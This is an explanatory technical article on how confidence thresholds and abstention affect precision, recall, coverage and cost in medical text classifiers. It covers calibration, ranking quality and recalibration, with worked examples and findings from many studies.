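# Confidence thresholds and abstention in medical text classifiers

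## What a confidence threshold does to precision and recall

A text classifier is a program that reads a document and assigns it labels from a fixed list. Hospitals and researchers use classifiers on discharge summaries, radiology reports and admission notes, for example to attach billing codes or to find every patient with a given disease. Most classifiers give each label a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. A confidence threshold is the lowest score at which the system outputs the label. If no score reaches the threshold, the system abstains, meaning it outputs no label. The document then either stays unlabelled or goes to a person or a second system for a decision, which is called deferral.

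People add a confidence threshold to get fewer wrong labels. It usually works, but it also leaves some true cases unlabelled. How many depends on the classifier's scores.

### From a clinical note to a score

*From Generative Modeling to Clinical Classification* (Irany and Akwafuo, 2026) describes how a classifier built on GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, processes radiology reports. The program splits the report into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. Twelve layers then revise these vectors, and each layer adds information from earlier tokens to a token's vector. The last token's vector, $h$, therefore carries information from all the text the model receives. GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens and the program drops the rest, so a diagnosis on the last page of a long discharge summary may have no effect on any score.

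A final layer turns $h$ into one raw number $z_c$ for each label $c$, by the formula $z = Wh + b$, where training has fixed $W$ and $b$. Two functions can turn the raw numbers into scores. The sigmoid treats each label separately:

$$\sigma(z_c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_c}}$$

It suits notes that can deserve several labels at once. A report may describe both edema and a pleural effusion, and both can score 0.9. The softmax makes the labels compete:

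$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax scores sum to one, which suits tasks where each document gets exactly one label. The scores are not guaranteed to be calibrated, so labels scored 0.9 may not be right nine times in ten.

Some classifiers produce no scores. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two designs for assigning codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the standard list of diagnoses. Discriminative coders score every code on the list and keep those above a threshold that the developers tuned on separate notes. Generative coders are language models that write the codes as text, so there is no score for each code to compare with a threshold. A developer can ask the model to state its confidence, but it may use only a few values. In *Multimodal Requirements Traceability Link Recovery in Industrial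 Settings* (2026), a software-engineering study, the stated values were mostly 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, so every threshold under 0.90 kept nearly the same set of answers.

### Deciding on one label, or withholding the top one

Scoring a document and acting on the score are separate problems. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the manual for the Python library scikit-learn, compares them to estimating the chance of rain and deciding whether to take an umbrella. When a label has two possible values, scikit-learn by default predicts the positive one if its probability exceeds 0.5. The manual warns that this default suits few real tasks, and that doctors looking for tumours may want a much lower threshold.

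A threshold can decide whether a single label applies, or it can withhold the top-scoring label when its score is too low. *Artifact-Controlled Multi-Vertebral Transfer Learning Ensemble for Patient-Level Three-Class Osteoporosis Screening* applies both to one model. The model sorts patients into three classes from spine images rather than text, but precision and recall are calculated the same way. When the researchers lowered the score needed for the osteoporosis label to 0.26, the model found 33 of the 43 patients with osteoporosis instead of 29, and false alarms rose from 12 to 21. In a separate analysis, they withheld every answer whose top score was below 0.64. This left 53 of the 190 patients without an answer, and 79.6% of the other 137 answers were correct.

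A missing label means "no" when the cut-off applies to one label, but "undecided" when the threshold applies to the top label. Both appear as a blank field in a database, so anyone reading the output needs to know which method was used.

If a two-class model's scores sum to one, the larger score is at least 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 or lower withholds nothing. With $k$ classes, the top score is at least $1/k$, so the same is true of thresholds up to $1/k$. The sepsis models in *Complete Blood Count and Monocyte Distribution Width–Based Machine Learning Algorithms*, which work from blood counts, use a threshold of 0.75 and give no diagnosis when the sepsis score lies between 0.25 and 0.75. With independent sigmoid scores, every label can score near zero, so even a low threshold can withhold predictions.

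### The measures

Take one label. True positives (TP) are the documents that get the label and deserve it, false positives (FP) get it without deserving it, and misses, or false negatives (FN), deserve it and don't get it. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

Precision is the share of documents given a label that were labelled correctly, and recall is the share of all documents belonging under that label that the classifier found. Medical papers usually call precision "positive predictive value" and recall "sensitivity".

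A system that abstains can also be described by its coverage, the share of all documents it labels, and its selective accuracy, which is its accuracy on those documents alone. *MoBayes* (2026), which describes a system for clinical conversations, defines coverage as the fraction of patients who receive a diagnosis and selective accuracy as the quality of those diagnoses. If a system has only one label to give, selective accuracy equals precision.

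The last measure concerns totals. The predicted-to-actual ratio divides the number of documents that get a label by the number that deserve it:

$$\frac{TP + FP}{TP + FN} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

A ratio above 1 means the system over-predicts, assigning the class more often than it occurs, because false positives outnumber misses. In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, a language model searched notes for patients who had recently been in a long-term care facility. At one hospital, 48 of 1,067 notes belonged to this class, so its prevalence (its true share of documents) was 4.5%. Recall was 96% and precision 40%, so the ratio was 2.4. Counting labels would therefore have given more than twice the true number of such patients.

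The ratio can also fall well below 1. Among the ICD coders that Wang and colleagues tested on the 50 most common codes, CAML, an older neural network, had 45.1% recall and 69.0% precision. It assigned about 65 codes for every 100 it should have assigned.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 notes, 100 of which describe a true case of some disease. Only the classifier's threshold changes.

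| Threshold | True positives | False positives | Missed cases | Precision | Recall | Predicted-to-actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 60 | 10 | 60% | 90% | 1.50 |
| 0.8 | 70 | 15 | 30 | 82% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 5 | 60 | 89% | 40% | 0.45 |

At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the system labels 50% more notes than it should. At 0.8 it labels slightly too few, and at 0.95 it labels fewer than half as many as it should.

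The second increase in the threshold is a worse trade-off than the first. Going from 0.5 to 0.8 removes 45 wrong labels and loses 20 right ones. Going from 0.8 to 0.95 removes another 10 wrong labels and loses 30 right ones, which is three true cases lost for each wrong label avoided. This is harder to see in the percentages, because precision still rises by seven points on the second step.

These threshold values mean little outside this model, because a threshold of 0.8 may be strict for one system and lax for another. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* compared several ways of predicting deaths in intensive care. The best threshold for XGBoost, a method built from decision trees, was well below 0.5, while the best thresholds for the language models ranged from 0.74 to 0.88.

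### Why recall cannot rise, and when precision does

Recall has a fixed denominator. The 100 true cases in the example are there whatever the threshold. Raising the threshold can take the label away from some of them and cannot give it to any new one, so the numerator shrinks or stays put. Recall therefore never rises with the threshold for a fixed model. (A retrained model is a different model, and its recall may be higher at every threshold.)

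Precision is less predictable than recall because both its numerator and its denominator change with the threshold. *Statistical Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Sequences* (2020) gives this reason for calling precision a non-monotone function of the threshold, meaning that it can rise or fall as the threshold increases. scikit-learn's *Precision-Recall* notes that if the threshold was too high, lowering it may add only true positives and raise precision.

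The exact condition takes a line of algebra. Let a higher threshold keep $n_k$ labels with precision $P_k$ and remove $n_r$ labels with precision $P_r$. Before the change, precision was

$$P_{\text{before}} = \frac{n_k P_k + n_r P_r}{n_k + n_r}$$

$P_{\text{before}}$ is a weighted average of $P_k$ and $P_r$, so it lies between them. Precision rises from $P_{\text{before}}$ to $P_k$ exactly when the removed labels were less precise than the ones that stayed ($P_r < P_k$).

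In the example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 removed 65 labels, of which 20 (31%) were correct, compared with 82% of the labels that remained. Raising it to 0.95 removed another 40, of which 30 (75%) were correct, compared with 89% of those that remained. Precision rose the second time, even though most of the removed labels were correct, because the remaining labels were correct more often. A rise in precision is therefore weak evidence that a threshold mostly removes errors. A higher threshold can also lower precision. If a threshold of 0.99 left 20 true positives and the same 5 false positives, precision would drop from 89% to 80%.

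*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves the general version for selective accuracy. Selective accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if, at every cut, the answers in any band just below the cut are no more accurate on average than the answers above it. Doku concedes that such conditions "essentially require that confidence means what it should," but anyone with labelled data can check them by sorting answers into bands by confidence score and looking for a band that is more accurate than all the answers above it combined.

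Doku ran this check on 10,000 hospital encounters that a model had sorted into twelve care pathways using diagnosis and procedure codes rather than notes. Accuracy rose with each confidence band, from 23.1% in the lowest to 93.9% in the highest. With no threshold, the model was right 34.8% of the time. At a threshold of 0.4, it classified 23% of encounters and was right on 64.3% of those. At 0.8, it classified 3% and was right on 93.0%, and at 0.95, it classified 0.9% and was right on 98.6%. The 0.95 threshold therefore kept only about 89 of the roughly 3,480 correct answers the model gave without a threshold.

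The condition fails in practice. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) tests thresholds on machine-written clinical summaries, withholding chunks of text that score too low on whether they are grounded in the source. For HuatuoGPT-7B, a model with medical training, withholding 20% of the output raised the share of faithful chunks from 61.7% to 72.6%. But for Qwen3-8B, a general model, when the strictest thresholds left fewer than 20% of chunks, those chunks were less faithful than the full output. Small numbers may explain part of such dips, since few labels remain at a very high threshold and a handful of errors can change precision by several points.

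### How to count the abstentions

All the recall figures so far count a withheld true case as a miss. Some evaluations leave out withheld documents, which makes the same system look much better.

Suppose that, in the 1,000-note example, notes scoring between 0.5 and the threshold go to a person, while notes under 0.5 count as a "no". At a threshold of 0.8, the system labels 70 of the 100 true cases, withholds 20 and wrongly rejects 10. Recall is 70% if withheld cases count as misses and 87.5% (70 of 80) if they are left out. At 0.95, the system labels 40 true cases and withholds 50, so the two figures become 40% and 80%. The 40% applies if nobody reviews the withheld notes, while the 80% covers only the cases the system decided itself and leaves a reviewer to find the 50 it withheld.

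Whether inconclusive answers count as errors can change which of two prompts scores higher. In *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound*, Soccio, Di Napoli and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 classify 300 masses on or near the ovary as benign or malignant from written ultrasound descriptions. One prompt produced 27 inconclusive answers, and a second, which added the result of a blood test, produced 13. When inconclusive answers count as errors, as in the paper's main analysis, accuracy is 73.3% with the first prompt and 74.7% with the second. When they are left out, the first prompt scores higher, at about 80.6% against 78.0%, because more of its answers were inconclusive and so were excluded.

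Excluding unclear cases can greatly raise precision, as it did in one study of heart scans. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography*, 78 of 285 blood vessels were too unclear to evaluate. Leaving them out raised precision for significant narrowing from 27% to 56% and accuracy from 66% to 87%.

For cases like these, *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends a conservative rule called "intention to diagnose". An indeterminate result counts as a miss in a patient who has the disease and as a false positive in a patient who does not. This is reasonable for a scan that should have been readable, but it fits a deliberate threshold badly. At 0.8 in the worked example, the 45 withheld non-cases would count as false positives, and precision would be 70 out of 130, or 54%, lower than with no withholding. Under this rule, a threshold can never reduce false positives, so every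 threshold looks harmful.

The same guide's other recommendation, to report positive, indeterminate and negative results in separate rows, transfers better to text classifiers. For the example at 0.8, the report would show 70 labelled, 20 withheld and 10 rejected among the true cases, and 15 labelled, 45 withheld and 840 rejected among the rest. A reader can compute any of the figures above from those six numbers.

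### A measured trade-off: industry codes

A threshold that raises precision can severely reduce recall, and one has to measure by how much. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Precision Estimates for Rule Based Text Classifiers* (2020), Nutaro and Ozmen applied a threshold of 0.9 to a keyword-based classifier of Reuters news stories. For stories about company acquisitions, precision on the test set rose from 63% to 97%, while recall fell from 95% to 9%.

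A more recent study of language models found that raising the threshold lost less recall for the precision gained. In *Dynamically Acquiring Text Content to Enable the Classification of Lesser-known Entities*, Alam and Riloff (2026) sorted little-known companies into 27 industry categories, using text from web searches and from summaries written by language models. They trained on 2,700 companies and tested on 1,800. They wanted to fill a database without a person checking each entry, but their best classifier, a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, had a precision of 82.7%, which was too low for that purpose. They could get no confidence scores from this generative model, so they tried thresholds from 0.60 to 0.85 on RoBERTa and Longformer, which score the categories directly.

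At a threshold of 0.60, Longformer reached 91% precision with 60% recall. At 0.85 it reached 96% precision with around 30% recall. These figures can be roughly illustrated with 100 companies, if we ignore that the study averaged its figures over categories. With no threshold, Longformer labels all 100 and gets about 76 right and 24 wrong. At 0.60 it gets 60 right and about 6 wrong, so it loses 16 right labels to avoid 18 wrong ones. At 0.85 it gets 30 right and about 1 wrong, so the second step loses another 30 right labels to avoid only about 5 wrong ones. As in the worked example, the later part of the increase loses more right labels for each error avoided than the early part. The exact numbers probably don't carry over to clinical notes, which are longer and often need several labels each.

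RoBERTa did worse than Longformer under the same thresholds, although it did slightly better without one. With no threshold and each model's best text, RoBERTa's F1 score (a single figure that combines precision and recall) was 0.763, against 0.750 for Longformer. Alam and Riloff say only that Longformer's confidence scores "proved more reliable". A threshold separates labels only by the order of their scores, so it raises precision only to the extent that wrong labels rank below right ones. The algebra above therefore suggests that more of RoBERTa's mistakes must have had high scores, where a threshold could not remove them without also removing many correct labels.

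## Deciding whether a missing label is safer than a wrong one

People often defend a high threshold by saying it makes a medical system more trustworthy. A wrong code can mislead the next doctor, or a researcher who never sees the note behind it. If the system outputs no code, a person can still read the note and decide. *DeepTag* (2018) makes this case for a program that assigns 42 codes to veterinary notes. Others may later use the codes to study how common a disease is, so the developers wanted the program to abstain rather than mislead them with badly wrong codes. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, add that communicating uncertainty could help medical software earn healthcare workers' trust, though they present this as an expectation rather than a measured result.

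The argument works best when the system withholds few labels. *A hierarchical method to automatically encode Chinese diagnoses through semantic similarity estimation* (2016) reports on a program that coded 79% of diagnoses at a threshold of 0.875, with an F-score of 97%. The program's developers concluded that these codes needed no manual check, so human coders would handle only the remaining fifth or so of the diagnoses.

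The case for leaving a label missing is weaker for a system like the care-pathway model that Doku tested, which classified only 3% of encounters at a threshold of 0.8. With 100,000 encounters a month, about 97,000 would still need a person, so safety would depend almost entirely on how staff handled them.

### Who notices a blank field

The argument assumes that someone notices the missing label and acts on it. In a research database, that may not happen. According to *Data Resource Profile* (2015), a guide to a database of British general-practice records, researchers must read the absence of a disease code as the absence of the disease. If a classifier supplied the codes and abstained on a patient with the disease, researchers would count that patient as not having it.

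Health records rarely note that a doctor looked for a disease and ruled it out, so a blank can mean either that the disease was ruled out or that nobody looked for it. *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* (2021) calls this problem "hidden missingness". A classifier that abstains adds a third possible meaning, that it processed the note but no score reached the threshold. Storing "withheld" as a separate value would at least distinguish abstentions from the other two cases.

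Clinicians can also take a missing warning to mean that nothing is wrong. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), participants wrote prescriptions with software that was supposed to warn them of errors. When it failed to warn them, they missed 28.7% more errors than in a control condition without the software. They were expecting a warning, so a visible "undecided" message might do less harm than no message.

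*MDEF-AI* (2026) proposes the term "AI omission trust" for treating the lack of an alert as evidence that a patient is safe. The paper predicts that this problem gets worse as clinicians trust a system more, though the idea is still theoretical. If the prediction is right, high precision would make a system's missing labels more dangerous, because it leads clinicians to trust the system more.

Even when staff know that a document needs review, they may not reach it soon. *Automated clinical coding* (2022) reports that a coder in NHS Scotland handles about 60 cases a day and that departments usually have a backlog that can take several months or more to clear. At that rate, if a department had 20,000 cases a month and its classifier withheld labels for a fifth of them, coding those cases would take about 67 coder-days a month.

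### The threshold when the system has to answer

The right threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a document deserves the label, $c_{FP}$ the cost of a false positive and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the system outputs the label, it is wrong with probability $1-p$, so the expected cost is $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$. If the system outputs "no", the expected cost is $p\,c_{FN}$. Outputting the label costs no more than outputting "no" when $(1-p)\,c_{FP} \le p\,c_{FN}$, which rearranges to

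$$p \ge \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general version in which correct decisions can be penalized too. In the simpler version, the threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false positive. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09, and the system should assign the label to many documents that probably don't warrant it. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

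The costs need not be in money; Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. Whoever sets them can easily underestimate the cost of a false positive by counting only the minutes someone spends dismissing it. *Deciding with the machine* (2026), an article about nursing, describes a ward nurse who has seen dozens of false sepsis alerts in a few weeks and now dismisses them by reflex. Each false alert makes the next true one easier to miss, and $c_{FP}$ should include that added risk.

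### Adding a cost for abstention

*The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) gives doctors a rule with a middle option between treating and not treating. It derives two threshold probabilities for a disease. Below the lower one, the doctor withholds treatment, and above the higher one, the doctor treats without further tests. Between them, the doctor orders a test and uses the result to decide whether to treat.

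Chow's reject rule, from C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), is the equivalent for classifiers. In its simplest form, every error carries a penalty of 1 and every abstention a penalty of $c$. The system outputs its most probable label only if that label's probability exceeds $1-c$. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) work through a yes-or-no case with $c = 0.2$ in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*. The system outputs "yes" above 0.8 and "no" below 0.2, and abstains in between. With two classes, abstention is worthwhile only if $c$ is under 0.5, since picking the likelier class is wrong at most half the time.

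Medical errors seldom cost the same in both directions. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, extends the rule to unequal costs. Let $c_A$ be the cost of abstaining, for example the time a reviewer needs. Outputting the label costs no more than abstaining when $(1-p)\,c_{FP} \le c_A$, and outputting "no" costs no more than abstaining when $p\,c_{FN} \le c_A$. The system should therefore

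- output the label when $p \ge 1 - c_A/c_{FP}$,
- output "no" when $p \le c_A/c_{FN}$,
- abstain in between.

There is a gap between the two limits only if

$$c_A < \frac{c_{FP}\,c_{FN}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

If abstention costs more than this, the system should never abstain, and the single threshold from the previous rule applies.

Suppose a false positive has a loss of 1, a miss has a loss of 10 and a review has a loss of 0.2. The upper limit is $1 - 0.2/1 = 0.8$ and the lower limit is $0.2/10 = 0.02$. There is a gap between them because 0.2 is well below 10/11. For a note with a 50% chance of describing the disease, the expected loss is 0.5 for outputting the label, 5 for outputting "no" and 0.2 for abstaining.

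If people read a blank as "no", abstaining on that note carries a penalty of 5, the same as rejecting it outright. The system then effectively has only two outputs, and the right threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.09.

The 1,000-note example from the previous section shows the size of the difference. In it, 100 notes describe true cases, and the system rejects any note that scores below 0.5. The middle column assumes that reviewers check every note that scores between 0.5 and the threshold and are always right.

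| Threshold | Total cost if people review withheld notes | Total cost if a blank means "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 160 | 160 |
| 0.8 | 128 | 315 |
| 0.95 | 126 | 605 |

Raising the upper threshold to 0.95 cuts the cost by about a fifth with reviewers but nearly quadruples it without them. Even with reviewers, 100 of the remaining cost units come from the 10 true cases that score below 0.5, which a higher upper threshold doesn't affect. Only a lower cut-off for rejection could send those cases to a reviewer, and it would also send some of the 840 notes that the system now rejects correctly.

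In the table, a threshold of 0.95 does slightly better than 0.8, although the rule gave 0.8 as the limit. The rule assumes the scores are calibrated probabilities, and these aren't. Only 75% of the labels scoring between 0.8 and 0.95 are correct, so reviewing them is slightly better than accepting them.

Scores can also be too low. Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, tested a simple word-based classifier that sorts IT support tickets into eight categories. Gupta assumed a cost of 1 for human review and 5 for sending a ticket to the wrong place, which again puts the break-even probability at 0.8. But 0.60 had the lowest average cost of the five thresholds tried on tickets set aside for choosing one. On the test tickets, it cut the share of all tickets sent to the wrong place from 15.3% to 3.5%, and the average cost per ticket from 0.763 to 0.472.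 A threshold of 0.80 would have cost 0.556. Gupta's accuracy figures imply that tickets scoring between 0.6 and 0.7 went to the right place about 85% of the time, which is above the break-even probability, so withholding them would have wasted reviewers' time.

### When reviewers miss documents or make mistakes

Gupta's calculation assumes that every withheld ticket ends up in the right place. Hospitals may fall somewhere between that and never looking at withheld notes at all. Suppose staff review a share $s$ of the withheld notes, whatever their scores, and everyone reads the rest as "no". The expected cost of abstaining is then $s\,c_A + (1-s)\,p\,c_{FN}$. Setting this equal to the cost of outputting the label gives a new upper limit:

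$$p = \frac{c_{FP} - s\,c_A}{c_{FP} + (1-s)\,c_{FN}}$$

With the same costs as before, the upper limit is 0.8 if staff review every withheld note. It drops to 0.41 if they review nine in ten, and to 0.15 if they review half. The lower limit stays at 0.02. When misses are weighted this heavily, a threshold of 0.8 is only right if staff review almost every withheld note.

Reviewers also make mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) includes this in a rule for checking data that software has extracted from documents. Let $q$ be the probability that an extracted value is correct, $L$ the cost of an error, $c$ the cost of a review and $r$ the chance that the value is still wrong afterwards. Review is cheaper than accepting the value when

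$$q < 1 - r - \frac{c}{L}$$

If $r + c/L$ is 1 or more, review is never worthwhile. The limit depends on how much harm an error does and how good the reviewers are, so one threshold won't suit every field in a document or every code in a medical system.

*Automated clinical coding* reports an average accuracy of around 83% for coding in the UK, with studies ranging from 50% to 98%. If 17% of reviewed labels stayed wrong, and the penalty was 1 for an error and 0.2 for a review, the confidence limit for accepting a label without review would fall from 0.8 to 0.63. If errors were not all equally bad, and a miss had ten times the penalty of a false positive, the limit would fall to about 0.25, assuming reviewers wrongly rejected 17% of true cases and wrongly accepted 17% of the others. The 17% is only a rough stand-in, because checking a suggested code is a different job from coding a record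 from scratch, but a hospital could measure its own reviewers' error rate on a sample of notes.

### Coding and cohorts, triage and screening

The safer choice depends largely on which documents a person will read anyway. In automatic coding, codes may enter the record unchecked while coders handle the blanks. A wrong code can stay in the record for years, whereas a missing one gets attention, which favours a high threshold. In triage and screening, staff usually examine only the patients or documents that the system flags. A false positive takes some of their time, but they may never find a miss, which favours a low threshold.

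Research cohorts mostly need precision, because a study of a disease is unreliable if many of its patients don't have it. *Identifying individuals with physician-diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease* (2017) makes this point about a search rule for a chronic lung disease. It also cites earlier work on two other rules for the same disease, one with a recall of over 90% and a precision of 58%, and the other with a recall of 71.9% and a precision of 71.2%. In a group with 1,000 true cases, the first rule would find at least 900 of them and add around 650 people without the disease. The second would find 719 and add about 290.

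The second list is probably better for a cohort, but the first might be better for inviting patients to a clinic, since staff could turn away the people who don't need it. The second list is also better for counting cases, because it has about 1,010 names for 1,000 cases. However, that total is nearly right only because the list's false positives and misses happen to cancel out. This is a problem for *DeepTag*, which cites studies of how common a disease is as a reason to abstain. A very high threshold makes the disease look rarer than it is unless someone codes the withheld notes.

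Screening programmes accept far lower precision. *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding* (2026) notes that a British standard for fast-track cancer referral uses clinical features with a precision of 3% or more. In the formula for a system that has to answer, 0.03 corresponds to treating a missed cancer as about 32 times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

In literature screening, a lower threshold can find more of the relevant articles but leave experts more to read. Van den Bulk, Bouzembrak and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic classification of literature in systematic reviews on food safety*, trained classifiers to pick out relevant articles from their titles and abstracts. At a threshold of 0.5, their best combination of models found 85.5% of the relevant articles with a precision of 85.4%, and it reduced the reading by 54.4%. They wanted a recall of at least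 95%, so they lowered the threshold until they reached it, at 0.25. Recall rose to 96.5%, but precision fell to 65.0% and the reduction in reading fell to 32.8%.

For every 1,000 articles, the experts would read about 216 more and find roughly 50 more relevant ones. The extra reading is justified if missing a relevant article is more than about three times as bad as reading an irrelevant one, which seems plausible for a systematic review. The figures may be slightly too favorable because van den Bulk and colleagues chose the threshold using the same articles they reported results on.

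More recently, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SUP-MIMIC*, tested 13 language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 200 diseases. The models classified intensive-care patients as "healthy" or "sick" for a given disease, using 448 measurements and other indicators per patient instead of clinical notes. At a threshold of 0.5, all 13 leaned towards "healthy". The models were also more confident in "healthy" answers than in "sick" ones.

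Yu and colleagues then kept the models the same but moved the threshold slightly, to the point where the miss rate equals the false-positive rate. This was between 0.43 and 0.48, depending on the model. Recall for sick patients rose by 10 to 15 points (from 52% to 65% for GPT-4o), and the rate of missed diagnoses fell by 20 to 25%.

The lower threshold also raised the number of false positives. If GPT-4o missed 35% of sick patients at the new threshold, it must also have wrongly diagnosed about 35% of patients without the disease, compared with roughly 15% by default. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 have the disease, the lower threshold would find 13 more cases and add about 180 false positives, or 14 for each extra case. With a miss counted as ten times as bad as a false positive, the added false positives would outweigh the extra cases found. If half the patients had the disease, there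 would be only about 1.5 extra false positives for each extra case, and the lower threshold would clearly be better.

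## Testing whether the scores separate right labels from wrong ones

The cost rules in the previous section assume that the scores are calibrated, so that a label scored 0.8 has an 80% chance of being right. A threshold also depends on ranking quality, which is how reliably right labels score higher than wrong ones. A classifier can be calibrated without ranking labels well, and vice versa. If right labels don't tend to score higher, raising the threshold removes right and wrong labels at similar rates.

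Suppose three classifiers read the same 1,000 notes and agree on every label. Each gets 700 labels right, and they differ only in their scores.

| Classifier | Scores | Calibrated? | Right labels score higher? | Result at a threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 for every note | Yes | No | Labels nothing |
| B | 0.99 for 600 notes (540 right), 0.95 for the other 400 (160 right) | No | Usually | Labels all 1,000, 70% right |
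| C | 0.90 for the same 600 notes, 0.40 for the other 400 | Yes | Usually, exactly as in B | Labels 600, 90% right |

Classifier A's scores are well calibrated, but they are useless for abstention because every threshold keeps either all the notes or none. B's scores work as well as C's for abstention, but only with a threshold between 0.95 and 0.99. Someone who assumed B's scores were calibrated and chose 0.8 would withhold nothing. Poor calibration is therefore a smaller problem than failing to separate right labels from wrong ones, because someone with labelled notes can find a threshold that works for B but not one that works for A.

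### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram is based on documents whose correct labels are known and which were not used to train the classifier. The classifier's labels for these documents are sorted by score into bins, often ten of equal width. Each bin is plotted as a point, with its average score on the horizontal axis and the share of its labels that were right on the vertical axis. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean the scores are too high, as with B's notes at 0.95, only 40% of which were labeled correctly.

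Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average distance between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of labels in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of labels in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of them that were right, and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average score. For B, the formula gives $0.6 \times |0.90 - 0.99| + 0.4 \times |0.40 - 0.95| = 0.274$. For A and C, it gives zero.

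The choice of bins affects what the diagram shows. With ten bins of equal width, both of B's scores fall in the top one. ECE is still 0.274, but the diagram has a single point, with an average score of 0.974 and an accuracy of 70%. It doesn't show that labels scored 0.99 were right much more often than those scored 0.95. When most scores are close to 1, as they often are with neural networks, the top of the range needs narrower bins.

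Because ECE weights each score range by the number of cases in it, it can miss errors among the few cases that score above a high threshold. Doku reports an ECE of 0.032 for the model that sorted 10,000 hospital encounters into care pathways, and calls it well calibrated. But 5,561 of those encounters scored 0.30 or less, and only 233 scored above 0.82. If all 233 had been wrong, ECE would have risen by only about 0.02. It almost entirely reflects encounters that a high threshold would withhold. It also hides that encounters scoring between 0.65 and 0.82 were right 86.1% of the time, so their scores were too low. Calculating the error separately for scores near and above the intended threshold is safer. A single ECE can also hide scores that are too high for one diagnosis and too low for another.

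### Measuring ranking quality

The usual measure of ranking quality is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right label has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Classifier A has an AUROC of 0.5, while B and C both have 0.79.

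Medical papers often report an AUROC, or "AUC", that measures how reliably patients with a disease score higher than patients without it. That figure is relevant when the threshold is used to decide whether one label applies. If the classifier instead withholds its top label when the score falls below the threshold, the AUROC has to compare the scores of right and wrong answers.

A risk-coverage curve shows the actual trade-offs. Sort the labels from the highest score to the lowest and go down the list. After each label, note the coverage so far and the risk, which is the share of the labels passed that were wrong. Plotting risk against coverage gives one point for every possible threshold. For the word-based classifier of IT support tickets that Gupta tested, six of the points are:

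| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong labels among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 15.3% |
| 0.5 | 81.0% | 7.9% |
| 0.6 | 70.5% | 5.0% |
| 0.7 | 60.1% | 3.2% |
| 0.8 | 48.7% | 1.8% |
| 0.9 | 33.7% | 0.6% |

(The 3.5% error rate given earlier for a threshold of 0.6 counted errors as a share of all tickets, including the withheld ones.)

Setting a threshold of 0.5 withholds 19% of tickets and nearly halves the risk. The last increase in the threshold withholds another 15% and lowers the risk by just over one point.

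Some papers summarize the risk-coverage curve by the area under it, where lower is better. This area depends on the model's overall error rate as well as how well its scores rank right labels above wrong ones, so a model that makes few errors has a low curve even if its ranking is poor. For choosing between two systems, it is more useful to compare their risk at a coverage the hospital could work with.

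### What recalibration can and cannot change

Temperature scaling is the most common way to repair calibration after training. It divides the raw number $z$ behind each score by a constant $T$, which the developers choose to fit a set of labelled documents. For a yes-or-no label, the new score is

$$\sigma(z/T) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}$$

When $T$ is above 1, the scores move towards 0.5. With $T = 2$, the new odds are the square root of the old odds. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or a score of 0.75. The notes that scored above 0.9 are exactly the ones that now score above 0.75, so a threshold of 0.75 on the new scores gives the same precision, recall and coverage as 0.9 did on the old ones.

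Temperature scaling therefore changes what a threshold means but not which trade-offs are available. It is still useful because the cost rules give the right threshold only when the scores are calibrated.

With three or more competing labels, temperature scaling can slightly change how notes rank by confidence. Suppose the three labels have raw numbers of 10, 9 and 0 for one note and 10, 8 and 8 for another. The top softmax scores are 0.73 and 0.79. With $T = 2$ they become 0.62 and 0.58, so the first note moves ahead of the second. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) cite earlier work in which this reordering brought small improvements, but argue that the effect is inherently limited. In their own tests on photographs in 100 categories, temperature scaling consistently lowered ECE but hardly changed how well abstention worked.

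Other methods can make the ranking worse. Histogram binning replaces all the scores in a range with one value. If 0.81 and 0.89 both become 0.84, no threshold can separate them.

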